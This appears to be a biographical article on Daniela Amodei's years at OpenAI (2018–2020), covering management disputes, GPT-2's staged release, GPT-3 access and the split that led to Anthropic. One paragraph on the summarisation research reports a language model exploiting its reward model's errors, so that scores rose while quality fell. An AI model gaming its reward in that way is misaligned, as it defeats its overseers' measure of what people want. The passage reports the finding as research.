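# Daniela Amodei at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020: managing people, safety and policy

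## OpenAI in 2018 and how Daniela Amodei came to work there

Daniela Amodei is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. She also chairs its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators before the company sold shares to the public. From 2018 to December 2020 she worked at OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. She managed engineers and staff there and finished as vice president of safety and policy. That post covered research into making AI systems do what people intend without serious harm, relations with governments, and advice on how OpenAI should release its models. Her older brother, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI throughout her time there and is now Anthropic's chief executive.

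Most accounts of how she got the job date from years later. The most detailed is a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the companies' leaders, but they attribute almost nothing to named sources. Daniela's own recollections come from interviews she gave as president of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

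### The laboratory after Musk

OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 60 employees in 2017. That year Elon Musk, then its main financial backer, asked two of its co-founders, the programmer Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Hagey and Jin report that between 10% and 20% of the staff then lost their jobs. Dario, who had joined in mid-2016, thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

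Musk left early in 2018. According to Big Think, he no longer wanted OpenAI to be an independent laboratory, and Sam Altman, another co-founder, did not want to work for him. Musk's funding ended when he left, so Altman had to find money for salaries. The investor Reid Hoffman committed another $10 million and later joined the board. Within the year Altman, who was already leading the laboratory in practice, gave up the presidency of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and became OpenAI's chief executive.

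Altman took over a divided management. In the Journal's account, he and Dario agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Dario said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Altman also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. When Dario learned this, he felt it conflicted with Altman's promise to him.

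An argument about governments had already pushed Dario close to leaving. In the autumn of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser he had hired suggested to the leadership that OpenAI could coordinate between AI companies and the US government, as a step towards an international arrangement for advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Dario considered selling it to Russia or China close to treason.

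Kevin Roose of The Atlantic reported a somewhat different version, which 龙 summarised in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In this version, the plan was Brockman and Sutskever's together, and it involved an auction among governments. Roose had five sources and a December 2017 email in which Dario warned colleagues that the plan would feed an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The email is good evidence that Dario objected at the time to something he understood as a sale. It is harder to tell how seriously anyone else took the idea, and Hagey and Jin write only that it circulated briefly within the organisation.

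OpenAI's leaders had quarreled over policy before Daniela had any part in it, and her brother was on one side.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that commits the organisation to developing AGI safely and for the benefit of everyone. The Charter also promises that if a safety-minded project with compatible aims comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. 龙 calls this unusual promise the merge-and-assist clause. Dario contributed considerably to the text. Hagey and Jin report that he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less, discussed the Charter on a podcast.

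### From politics to Stripe

Daniela was not an obvious hire for a research laboratory. She has a degree in English literature, and after graduating in 2009 she worked in global health, on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill. In an interview at Stanford's business school, published in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026), she imagined a stranger reading her CV and asking, "What is this lady actually good at?" She answered that she is a generalist who learns quickly across fields.

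Her time at Stripe, an online payments company, best explains the hire. She joined in 2013 as a technical recruiter and then became a risk program manager, according to Cox (2026), in *Dispatch from Anthropic*. A technical recruiter finds and screens engineers, and risk work at a payments company largely means limiting fraud and losses. By her own account, Stripe had about 40 people when she arrived. OpenAI after the layoffs was not much bigger, so she had already helped to staff a technical organisation as it grew from about that size.

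She told the Stanford audience that she had spent "almost six years" there. That fits a start in 2013 and a move in 2018 only if she started early in 2013 and left late in 2018, and she may have been rounding up. In the same interview, she explained how she managed among researchers without a technical degree. She said that working with engineers for years and growing up with a brother who became a physicist had taught her not to be afraid of technology, and that she asked questions until she understood the answers. She also described knowing which work was hers and which was the researchers'. She said she could not have trained OpenAI's language models, but she could do some other things better than the people training them.

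Later writers have found more of a pattern in Daniela Amodei's career than she does; she laughed at the idea that she had ever had a career plan. *The Face Behind Anthropic's Success*, a profile in the newsletter The AI Corner, treats risk and recruiting as a single skill and presents each of her jobs as controlling systems that grow faster than their safeguards. The best support for this comes from a Future of Life Institute podcast in early 2022. According to the newsletter, she said there that payments is heavily regulated and that it had struck her that AI, with far greater reach, was not. The remark shows that she later drew on her Stripe experience when thinking about AI policy, but it is weak evidence about why OpenAI hired her in 2018.

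### Who recruited her

Brockman did, according to Hagey and Jin. He had been one of Stripe's earliest employees and had met her there. By 2016 he regularly visited the San Francisco house that she shared with Dario and her then fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman had tried to recruit Dario to OpenAI's founding team in 2015 and failed, though Dario joined the following year. Roose's forthcoming book, *The AGI Chronicles*, supports the view that Brockman and Daniela were friends. Citing the book, 李 writes in *毛绒玩具当“顾问”？* that Brockman gave a speech at Daniela and Karnofsky's wedding in 2017.

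Her own account, at least the one she gave at Stanford, is less specific. Summing up her career, she covered her move from Stripe to OpenAI in half a sentence, saying that "things really just snowballed", and credited no one with bringing her in. Cox writes that Daniela "joined her brother" at OpenAI, which could suggest that she got the job through Dario.

These accounts are compatible, since Brockman may have approached her while Dario's presence made OpenAI attractive. The Journal's version is preferable because it is the most specific and fits what Roose found about the friendship. It also makes the hire a little odd, because Dario had told Altman early that year that he would stay only if Brockman was not in charge. It is unclear whether Brockman knew of that condition when he approached her. The friendship ended during their years as colleagues.

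### A brother in research and a husband on the board

Two of Daniela's relatives held power at OpenAI when she arrived. One was Dario, a senior research leader. Hagey and Jin write that he was research director during the early work on language models and was promoted to vice president of research in 2019. In an email that November, Altman told the board that Dario would report directly to him.

Karnofsky, by then her husband, sat on OpenAI's board throughout her employment. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) gives his term as 2017 to 2021. He was also a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good and counts advanced AI among the gravest dangers. The board seat is the more awkward of the two ties because a nonprofit's board oversees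 its chief executive, so Altman answered in part to the husband of one of his managers.

Some of these family ties were public a year before Daniela joined OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the $30 million grant to OpenAI that brought Karnofsky his board seat. The page disclosed that Dario advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister. The disclosure concerned a funder's conflict of interest in making a grant. It predated Daniela's job, so it did not cover Karnofsky being a director while she was an employee. Mathews and Goldman describe the family ties but do not report what OpenAI did about them after 2018, for example whether Karnofsky stayed out of board discussions about his wife's pay or promotion.

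Brockman, a friend, is the only person named in these accounts as having recruited her, and nothing in them shows that she owed the job to her family. Her family ties matter more for what came afterwards, because a dispute between her and another executive could also involve her brother, and could end up before a board that included her husband.

### Her titles, and the disagreements over them

All the accounts agree that she joined in 2018, but they differ on what she did first and on her final title. Fortune's *Daniela Amodei*, a short undated profile, has the fullest list of her roles.

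| Account | Earlier work at OpenAI | Final title |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Engineering manager and vice president of people | Senior vice president of safety and policy |
| Cox | Research operations, safety and policy | Vice president of safety and policy |
| To Vima (Wall Street Journal) | Engineering management and recruiting | None given |
| 李 (from Roose's book) | Moved into managing technical teams some time after joining | None given |
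| The AI Corner | Managed the team through GPT-2, a language model of 2019 | Vice president of safety and policy |

Amodei was most likely an engineering manager first, then vice president of people (the executive in charge of hiring and staff matters), then vice president of safety and policy. The first step is the least certain. Fortune says she started in engineering management, while 李 says she moved into it later, which would suggest that she began with something else. That was probably recruiting, which had been her first job at Stripe and which Hagey and Jin list among her duties. They call her a "jill-of-all-trades", and in a laboratory of that size she may well have done both jobs from the beginning and received the titles later.

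"Vice president" is a safer title than "senior vice president" because only Fortune includes the word "senior". Cox and the newsletter both leave it out, though they may have drawn on the same biography, which would make them one source. The Fortune profile also misdates her departure from OpenAI, placing it three years after she joined in 2018, when she left in December 2020.

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018 and almost certainly became vice president of safety and policy later. Cox writes that she "ultimately" held the post, and Fortune also places it last among her roles there. Some short biographies give it as her title when she joined.

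The order of Daniela's promotions is clearer than their dates. In March 2020, Altman asked the members of the executive team to review one another, and Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela. She was therefore on that team by then, but she could have held either of her two vice presidencies. She held the safety and policy post later in her time at OpenAI. Before that, she mostly managed people, which for a time included jointly leading OpenAI's language-model project.

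## Managing technical teams and staff, 2018 to 2019

An engineering manager hires people for a technical team, agrees with them what to do first, gets them what they need from the rest of the organisation and settles their disputes. In a research laboratory, a senior scientist usually decides which experiments to run. Daniela had no technical degree and left those decisions to the scientists.

Amodei described managing technical teams in a Stanford talk, *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2024). She said her approach works only if the team has someone with a strong technical vision, because she cannot supply one. Managing researchers is then not so different from managing salespeople, she said. The manager has to work out what the problem is, what resources it will take and how everyone will know whether they have succeeded.

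Technical disagreements were harder because when two strong researchers who reported to her disagreed, she could not tell which of them was right. She usually told them to keep talking until they had settled it, and she doubted that she should be the arbiter at all. She acknowledged that when two departments want different things, she may not know either field well enough to see what one of them is missing. She also said that the people who report to her mostly describe her as supportive and demanding. That is her own summary of reviews from her whole career, so it is weak evidence of how she managed at OpenAI.

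In the same answer she mentioned "managing the language team or interpretability". Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. She did not say which company she meant, and Anthropic also has an interpretability team. OpenAI is more likely, because she was speaking of the past and other evidence indicates that she managed language work there. She also said that one of her co-founders had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, so the company had such work for her to manage. Other descriptions are vaguer. Her host at Stanford said that she had managed "the people and research engineering teams", and the journalist Steven Levy, introducing her in WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025), said that she had headed engineering teams.

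Her teams included people who later founded Anthropic with her. In the 2026 interview that McDowell published, she said that the other five co-founders had all reported to her or to Dario at OpenAI, and she thought most had reported to both. She did not say whether they reported to both at once or at different times. Either way, it is hard to separate her authority over these researchers from her brother's.

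Her duties included recruiting, but neither the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima nor her own interviews name anyone she hired.

### The dispute over the language project

The same article contains the only detailed story about her as a manager in these years. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for OpenAI's GPT series of text-generating models. Brockman wanted to join this new research, but Dario, then research director, did not want Brockman involved at all.

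Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario to let Brockman join the language project. Daniela, who was leading it with Radford, told Brockman he could not work on it. Altman then asked her whether she could find a way to include him. She offered to stop leading the project instead. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

The argument then spread to a staff meeting. Dario listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified. He felt that senior executives were using his preferences to fight one another. Brockman and Altman reluctantly agreed that Brockman would stay off the project.

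Daniela clearly had a say in who worked on the project. She turned Brockman down even though he had co-founded OpenAI and recruited her. When she offered to step down, Altman chose to keep her, which shows that he valued her. But he had another reason to give way, because Dario also wanted Brockman out and had earlier agreed to stay at OpenAI only if Brockman was not in charge. It is impossible to tell whether Daniela could have kept Brockman out if her brother had wanted him in.

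Hagey and Jin's article does not give her reasons or quote any of the five participants on the dispute. She may have been protecting Radford, the kind of technical lead she later said she depended on. She may have agreed with Dario about Brockman, or thought another senior person would make the project harder to run. Her refusal does not contradict what she said at Stanford about leaving disputes to the researchers, because she was talking about technical questions, and deciding who joins a team is ordinary management.

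The date of the dispute is also uncertain, but it was before Dario's promotion to vice president in 2019, because he was still research director. Brockman was not cut off from the project's results, since OpenAI thanked him for comments on a draft of its February 2019 announcement of its next language model.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

That model was GPT-2, which OpenAI describes in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers used only those whose links on Reddit had received at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as the first GPT.

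GPT-2 could answer some questions, summarise and translate without being trained for those particular tasks, though not as well as specialised systems. It set records on several tests of language prediction. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it got 63% right, compared with a previous best of 59% and more than 95% for people. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

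OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but not the training data or training code. The announcement cited the Charter, in which OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

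In May 2019 OpenAI turned this into a two-part plan. Under staged release, it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch what people did with each. It would also share the unreleased versions with selected research partners.

| Date | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Published a technical paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Gave partners the two larger versions and published sample outputs from all four |
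| August 2019 | 774 million | Published a report on the release and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.

The partners studied different dangers. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Someone had hand-picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result does not apply to the model's unedited output. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72. OpenAI cited that small gap in November as a reason for releasing the full model. The gap also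 means that releasing the smaller version in August had already made most of the persuasive power public.

An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Detection was not good enough to stop this. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no actual cases.

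OpenAI acknowledged in its original announcement that others could build GPT-2, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, but no group that had replicated the full model had published it. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example, including the company Hugging Face, which decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. By November, others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case.

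Another weakness was that OpenAI controlled who saw the unreleased versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic report, recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Otherwise it may look as if outside testers could lose their access for publishing unflattering results. The report accepts the aim of staged release, which it describes as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

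GPT-2's nine-month release is weak evidence about whether the caution was necessary. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have helped. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The strongest case for its approach is that a delay of a few months let it learn a good deal about persuasion and detection before releasing the full model.

Daniela's part in this is harder to establish. OpenAI credits the February announcement to seven people but does not specify what each did. She is listed fourth, with her first name misspelled as "Daniella". The others are Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Sutskever. She was not among the eight people who signed the May update, which introduced staged release by name. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the main report on the release, is by Irene Solaiman and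 colleagues and does not list her as an author.

OpenAI credited her with helping to write the original announcement, and according to the Journal she led the language project jointly with Radford. She therefore probably took part in discussions about withholding the model. This does not show that she devised the staged release, and the people who signed the May update have a better claim to that. Her absence from the later documents does not prove that she had stopped contributing, because managers often do work that no author list records. She may also have moved to another job by then.

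### Vice president of people

That job was probably vice president of people, the title Fortune gives. Levy said only that Amodei was head of people "for a while". No account gives the dates, and she may have kept some of her engineering teams while in that role.

A vice president of people usually runs recruiting, pay and benefits, and performance reviews, and handles complaints. Handling complaints must have been delicate at OpenAI, because an employee with a grievance against Dario would normally have taken it to the head of people, who was his sister. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI made other arrangements for such cases.

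OpenAI's staff about doubled in less than two years. The layoffs of 2017 had left it with roughly 50 people, and in March 2019 it put the number at around 100. At least half of the people there by then had therefore arrived after the layoffs, though some of that hiring took place before Daniela joined.

In March 2019 OpenAI also changed its legal form, setting up a company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the original nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donations were likely to bring in, and Microsoft invested in the new company that summer. The change also let OpenAI give its staff a financial stake. A nonprofit has no shares to give its employees, while Google and others competing for the same researchers could offer stock worth a great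 deal.

After changes like these, somebody has to write new contracts, decide how large a stake each employee gets and explain to people who joined a charity why they now work for a company with investors. If Daniela was already head of people, much of this work would have fallen to her. But there is no public evidence that she designed the pay scheme or helped choose the new structure.

No hiring method, pay policy or review system at OpenAI can be traced to Daniela Amodei. In 2024 she told a Stanford eCorner audience that she had "something like 12 or 15 years worth" of performance reviews and called them a huge gift, because colleagues had noticed much the same things about her throughout. That period includes her years at OpenAI, so she probably received reviews there, but she did not say that she had introduced them.

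## Leading safety and policy in 2020

Daniela was vice president of safety and policy by the time she left OpenAI in December 2020, though it is unclear when she took the post. That year OpenAI finished GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and began selling access to it.

### Who ran the teams

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, ran policy. Among the safety researchers, Paul Christiano led a team that worked on making language models do what people want, and Chris Olah led interpretability research. Each field therefore had a specialist in charge, which suited Daniela Amodei, who said she could not supply the technical vision herself.

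The best evidence of who reported to her is her recollection that Anthropic's other five co-founders, including Clark and Olah, had all worked under her or Dario. Clark very likely reported to her, because policy was half of her title. She probably managed Olah's team at some point too, since she once mentioned managing interpretability. Her recollection about the co-founders does not cover Christiano, who did not join Anthropic. He may well have reported to her, because his work fell within safety, but that is a guess from her title.

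Dario may also have led some of the same teams. According to a short biography from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Dario Amodei*, he set OpenAI's overall research direction and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also led several long-term safety teams, according to the biography, and their work included making AI systems easier to interpret and giving them human preferences, which were Olah's and Christiano's subjects.

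Both siblings could have led these researchers, in different ways. Dario was a scientist and vice president of research, so he probably had more say in what they studied, while Daniela probably managed them much as she had managed her earlier technical teams. Policy was more clearly Daniela's responsibility. The biography mentions no policy work among Dario's duties at OpenAI, although he took a strong interest in the subject.

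### What the teams produced

In September, Christiano's team published its best-known work of the year, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Nisan Stiennon and eight colleagues, including Christiano, Dario and Radford, tried to train a language model to write summaries that people liked. The usual method was to train a model to imitate human-written summaries. A model trained that way copies the bad habits in its examples along with the good ones, and the training doesn't treat important mistakes as worse than minor ones.

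The researchers collected posts from Reddit and paid raters to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. They used more than 64,000 of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores summaries to predict which one a person would prefer. If two summaries score a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so equal scores mean even odds. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that its summaries scored higher, while penalising it for writing too differently from how it originally did.

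In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model about ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The models trained with human feedback also summarised news articles well without further training on news.

The researchers also found that when they pushed the language model too hard towards a high score, the score kept rising while human raters judged the summaries to be getting worse. The reward model only approximated what people wanted, and the language model had learned to exploit its errors. OpenAI still went on to use a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

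Olah worked on a different problem. Nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from its parameters. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and five colleagues examined a network that recognises objects in photographs. They found individual units that respond to curves, wheels or windows, and traced how the network combines them. One unit, for instance, detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of an image and wheels in the lower part. The results were encouraging, but the researchers had inspected only a small part of one network, largely by hand. Some units also responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which makes it hard to say what they represent.

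The policy staff worked on how outsiders could check AI companies' claims about themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020) had nearly 60 authors from 30 organisations. Miles Brundage of OpenAI was the first author, and Clark was another. A company can announce that its system is safe or that it protects users' privacy, but a customer or regulator usually cannot test this. The report proposes ten remedies, including independent auditors, rewards for people who find safety flaws or bias, a shared record of AI accidents, and public money for computing so that academics can test companies' claims.

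Daniela is not an author of any of these three works. If she managed the people who wrote them, she may have helped to hire them, protect their time or find them money, but it would be wrong to credit her with the ideas.

### Who could use GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could often get it to do a new task by typing in a few examples, without any retraining. In one of the paper's experiments, people trying to tell its short news articles from human-written ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

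In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected customers through an API, an online service that let them send text to the model and get text back while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. This solved a problem that the staged release of GPT-2 had not, which was that OpenAI could not take back a model after publishing it. With the API, OpenAI could see how customers used GPT-3 and could cut off their access. It gave this control as one reason for selling a service instead of publishing the model. Another was to raise money for research.

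OpenAI now had to decide which customers to admit. It kept a waiting list and announced that it would end access for harmful uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. During the trial it also began to review customers' applications before their public release. Reviewers considered how risky an application was, how freely its users could direct the model and who those users would be. The policy team was responsible for advising on such questions, but refusing an application also meant losing a possible customer.

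Two disputes about access have become public, both through Roose's article in The Atlantic. He interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat messages.

The first dispute was over which customers had already been let into the private trial. As 龙 retells it, Dario asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and Altman sent him one. Dario later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had never mentioned. He was already keeping a record of occasions on which he thought Altman had misled him, and he added this one. A looser Chinese retelling, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), adds that Dario suspected managers of bypassing the normal approval process to speed up sales.

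The two lists may not prove that, because one could have been newer than the other or included people whom OpenAI had approved but not yet invited. Neither retelling includes Altman's explanation. But the episode shows that Dario, the vice president of research, did not trust the information he was getting about who was using GPT-3.

Daniela does not appear in the story, which is a little surprising because checks on customers were so close to her job. If her department had kept the full list, Dario could have asked his sister for it. He asked Altman instead, which suggests that somebody else controlled admissions, although he may only have wanted to see what Altman would tell him.

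Clark had more success in the second dispute. Altman met the musician Kanye West in 2020 and suggested letting him try GPT-3 during the private trial. This was probably around September, because West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Clark objected, and West did not get access. According to 量子位, Clark thought it was too risky to give a powerful, unfinished model to such a controversial public figure.

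Daniela does not appear in this story either. She may have supported Clark, who was probably reporting to her, but he deserves the credit for stopping the idea. His success shows that the head of policy could talk Altman out of admitting a particular person. It is weaker evidence that the policy team could have stopped an important customer, because OpenAI probably lost very little by turning West away. Clark's success also depended on his hearing about the plan in time. An objection like this is much weaker than a formal right to block a release, which Dario asked for later in the year.

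### Brockman's review and her reply

The main criticism of Daniela's own management came before any of this, after a confrontation with Altman that the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima places a few months after November 2019. Altman called her and Dario into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another senior executive had told him so. Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

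Altman's suspicion was serious because the board could dismiss him and Daniela's husband sat on it. But the one witness he had cited did not support him, and Hagey and Jin do not name her. Their article does not establish whether anyone had organised complaints to the board.

By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes so that she could get her way. Before giving it to her, he showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela wrote a long, point-by-point rebuttal. The argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review from her file.

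Neither document's text is public, so the accusation is difficult to judge. It is also unclear which processes Brockman meant. They could have been steps for hiring or assessing staff, since she had recently been head of people and may still have held that job, or rules for research or for releasing models. They were not checks on GPT-3's customers, because the API did not open until three months later.

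The complaint probably had some basis. Daniela had already kept Brockman off the language project, so he had seen her use a manager's authority against a founder. He was a fast, prolific programmer from start-ups, and extra approvals would have irritated him even if they were sensible. A person who designs an approval process also gains power over everyone who has to go through it, whether she wants that power for herself or wants to prevent a bad decision.

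But Brockman had lost that fight and Altman had recently accused her of plotting against him, so neither was a neutral judge of her. Altman also took a side in a quarrel between two of his executives by approving the review in advance. Brockman's offer to withdraw the review could mean that her reply had persuaded him, or only that he wanted the argument to stop. The fairest conclusion is that two of OpenAI's most powerful people thought she used procedure to get her way, and that she disputed this in detail.

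### Murati and the argument from safety

李 writes that after Daniela moved into managing technical teams, she disagreed with both Brockman and Mira Murati. Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, was then its vice president of applied AI and partnerships, responsible for turning research into products and finding organisations to use them. 龙 says that Daniela's conflicts with management grew as she took over more technical teams.

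Only 量子位 says that these conflicts were about safety, and it is the least careful of the three articles, all of which retell Roose. Safety is a plausible cause, because Murati's side of OpenAI wanted customers and Daniela's was supposed to worry about what customers might do. None of the articles describes a particular argument between the two women, however, and they could equally have disagreed about staff, budgets or who was in charge of what.

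Roose also learned that, while at OpenAI, Daniela thought through problems of this kind with Karnofsky by giving their stuffed animals different personalities and imagining how each would handle a difficulty at work. 李 describes a cat that favoured skipping unnecessary meetings, a pink bear that was organised and demanding, and a panda that argued for compassion. Daniela told Roose in 2023 that this was very useful for analysing personality types. Almost nobody at OpenAI knew about it. The habit suggests that she made some effort to see disputes from other people's positions, though Brockman evidently saw no benefit from it.

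Colleagues also complained about how Dario argued. One former colleague told Roose that he would say OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that "because safety" became a shortcut to winning any argument. This greatly annoyed people outside the safety teams, since anyone who disputed a claim about safety risked looking as if they did not care about it.

Staff also noticed that the people around Dario were keeping to themselves. They had private Slack channels and used safety jargon that other employees did not understand. 龙 says that both siblings built up this inner circle in 2020. 李 presents it as Dario's and writes that its members met and communicated outside the company's normal structure. According to 量子位, Daniela smoothed relations within the group because she was better with people than her brother.

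The complaint about "because safety" made Daniela's job harder, although it was not about her. She was in charge of safety, and people who thought her brother Dario used the word to get his way had a reason to suspect her rules too. Dario, by contrast, believed that managers would drop any safeguard once it got in the way of making money, so he put little value on safeguards that depended on their goodwill.

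## The departure and the founding of Anthropic

### The Microsoft investment

Dario's distrust of OpenAI's managers grew in 2019, while the company was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. He worried about the Charter's merge-and-assist clause, the promise to help a safer project that came close to AGI. The most likely way to keep that promise was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, and a large investor might object. According to 龙, Dario therefore insisted that Microsoft must have no power to block an acquisition.

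The two Chinese retellings of Roose's Atlantic article differ on what Altman then told Dario. In 龙's version, Altman said Microsoft had rejected the condition. Dario believed Altman had either given it up to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied. In 量子位's version, Altman promised to deal with the matter, but left it out of the contract and let Dario think he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

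The journalist Karen Hao also describes Dario's anger over the deal in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. She writes that he saw Altman's lack of openness about it as immoral and a potential danger to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary business manoeuvring. Her book came out before Roose's article, so there probably was a dispute, though both writers may have heard of it from the same people. It is much harder to say whether Altman lied, because the contract could show what rights Microsoft received but not what Altman told Dario.

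Altman had reasons to be impatient too. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Dario's safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment by months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. Altman needed the money, and GPT-3 came nowhere near AGI, so he must have seen the delay as a serious setback caused by a mistaken fear.

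Daniela does not appear in any of these accounts of the Microsoft deal. Her own quarrel with Altman came a few months later.

### Planning to leave

In 2019 Dario emailed colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who studied how language models improve as they grow, suggested that they take the people who cared most about safety and start a company.

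Then, in late 2019 or early 2020, Altman accused the siblings of organising complaints to the board. Dario's other grievances mostly concerned things Altman had told him alone, but this time Daniela was in the room and heard Altman's supposed source contradict him.

By late 2020 a group of seven had formed around Dario. They set up a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a negotiator's fallback if talks fail. According to 量子位, they used the channel to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money, how many AI chips they needed and what to call the company.

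Someone at OpenAI could fairly call the plan for a new company plotting, but it does not show that Altman's accusation was right. Months before the plan took shape, he had accused the siblings of turning colleagues against him with the board.

### The conditions for staying

Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. In the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, Dario said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Roose found that Dario also wanted the safety team to be able to veto new product releases, a condition both retellings include. 量子位 specifies that this meant the team Dario led.

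A veto would have let Dario hold up products that OpenAI needed to sell, without having to persuade Altman the way Clark had over Kanye West. Reporting to the board would have taken him out of Altman's control. Few chief executives would have accepted both demands, and it was harder for Altman because Dario's brother-in-law sat on the board.

OpenAI refused the veto. According to 龙, Dario had expected this and hoped the demand would push Altman to compromise. The demand is still good evidence of what Dario thought was wrong, since he could have asked for money or a grander title. It is weaker evidence that he would have stayed if Altman had agreed, because he had also ruled out working with Brockman.

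These conditions were Dario's. None of the accounts gives separate terms on which Daniela would have stayed.

### The exit terms

When it was clear that Altman would not agree, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela led the negotiations with them, which were nicknamed "the divorce". Leading these talks is the most important thing she is known to have done in the break with OpenAI.

Under the terms given in 龙, the departing group had a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI employees it wanted, and promised in return not to poach any more for a year. It could take some internal research documents. The two sides also signed an agreement not to disparage each other in public.

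The recruiting window was probably the most valuable term for the new company, because seven people could not build large language models alone. Permission to take documents also made a later dispute over stolen research less likely. OpenAI could be fairly sure that, after those few weeks, the new company would not recruit its staff for a year. The deal was reasonable for both sides, but there is no record of which terms Daniela asked for and which she conceded.

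Her husband was still on OpenAI's board, so she was negotiating against an organisation he had a duty to protect. The accounts of the talks do not mention whether he recused himself.

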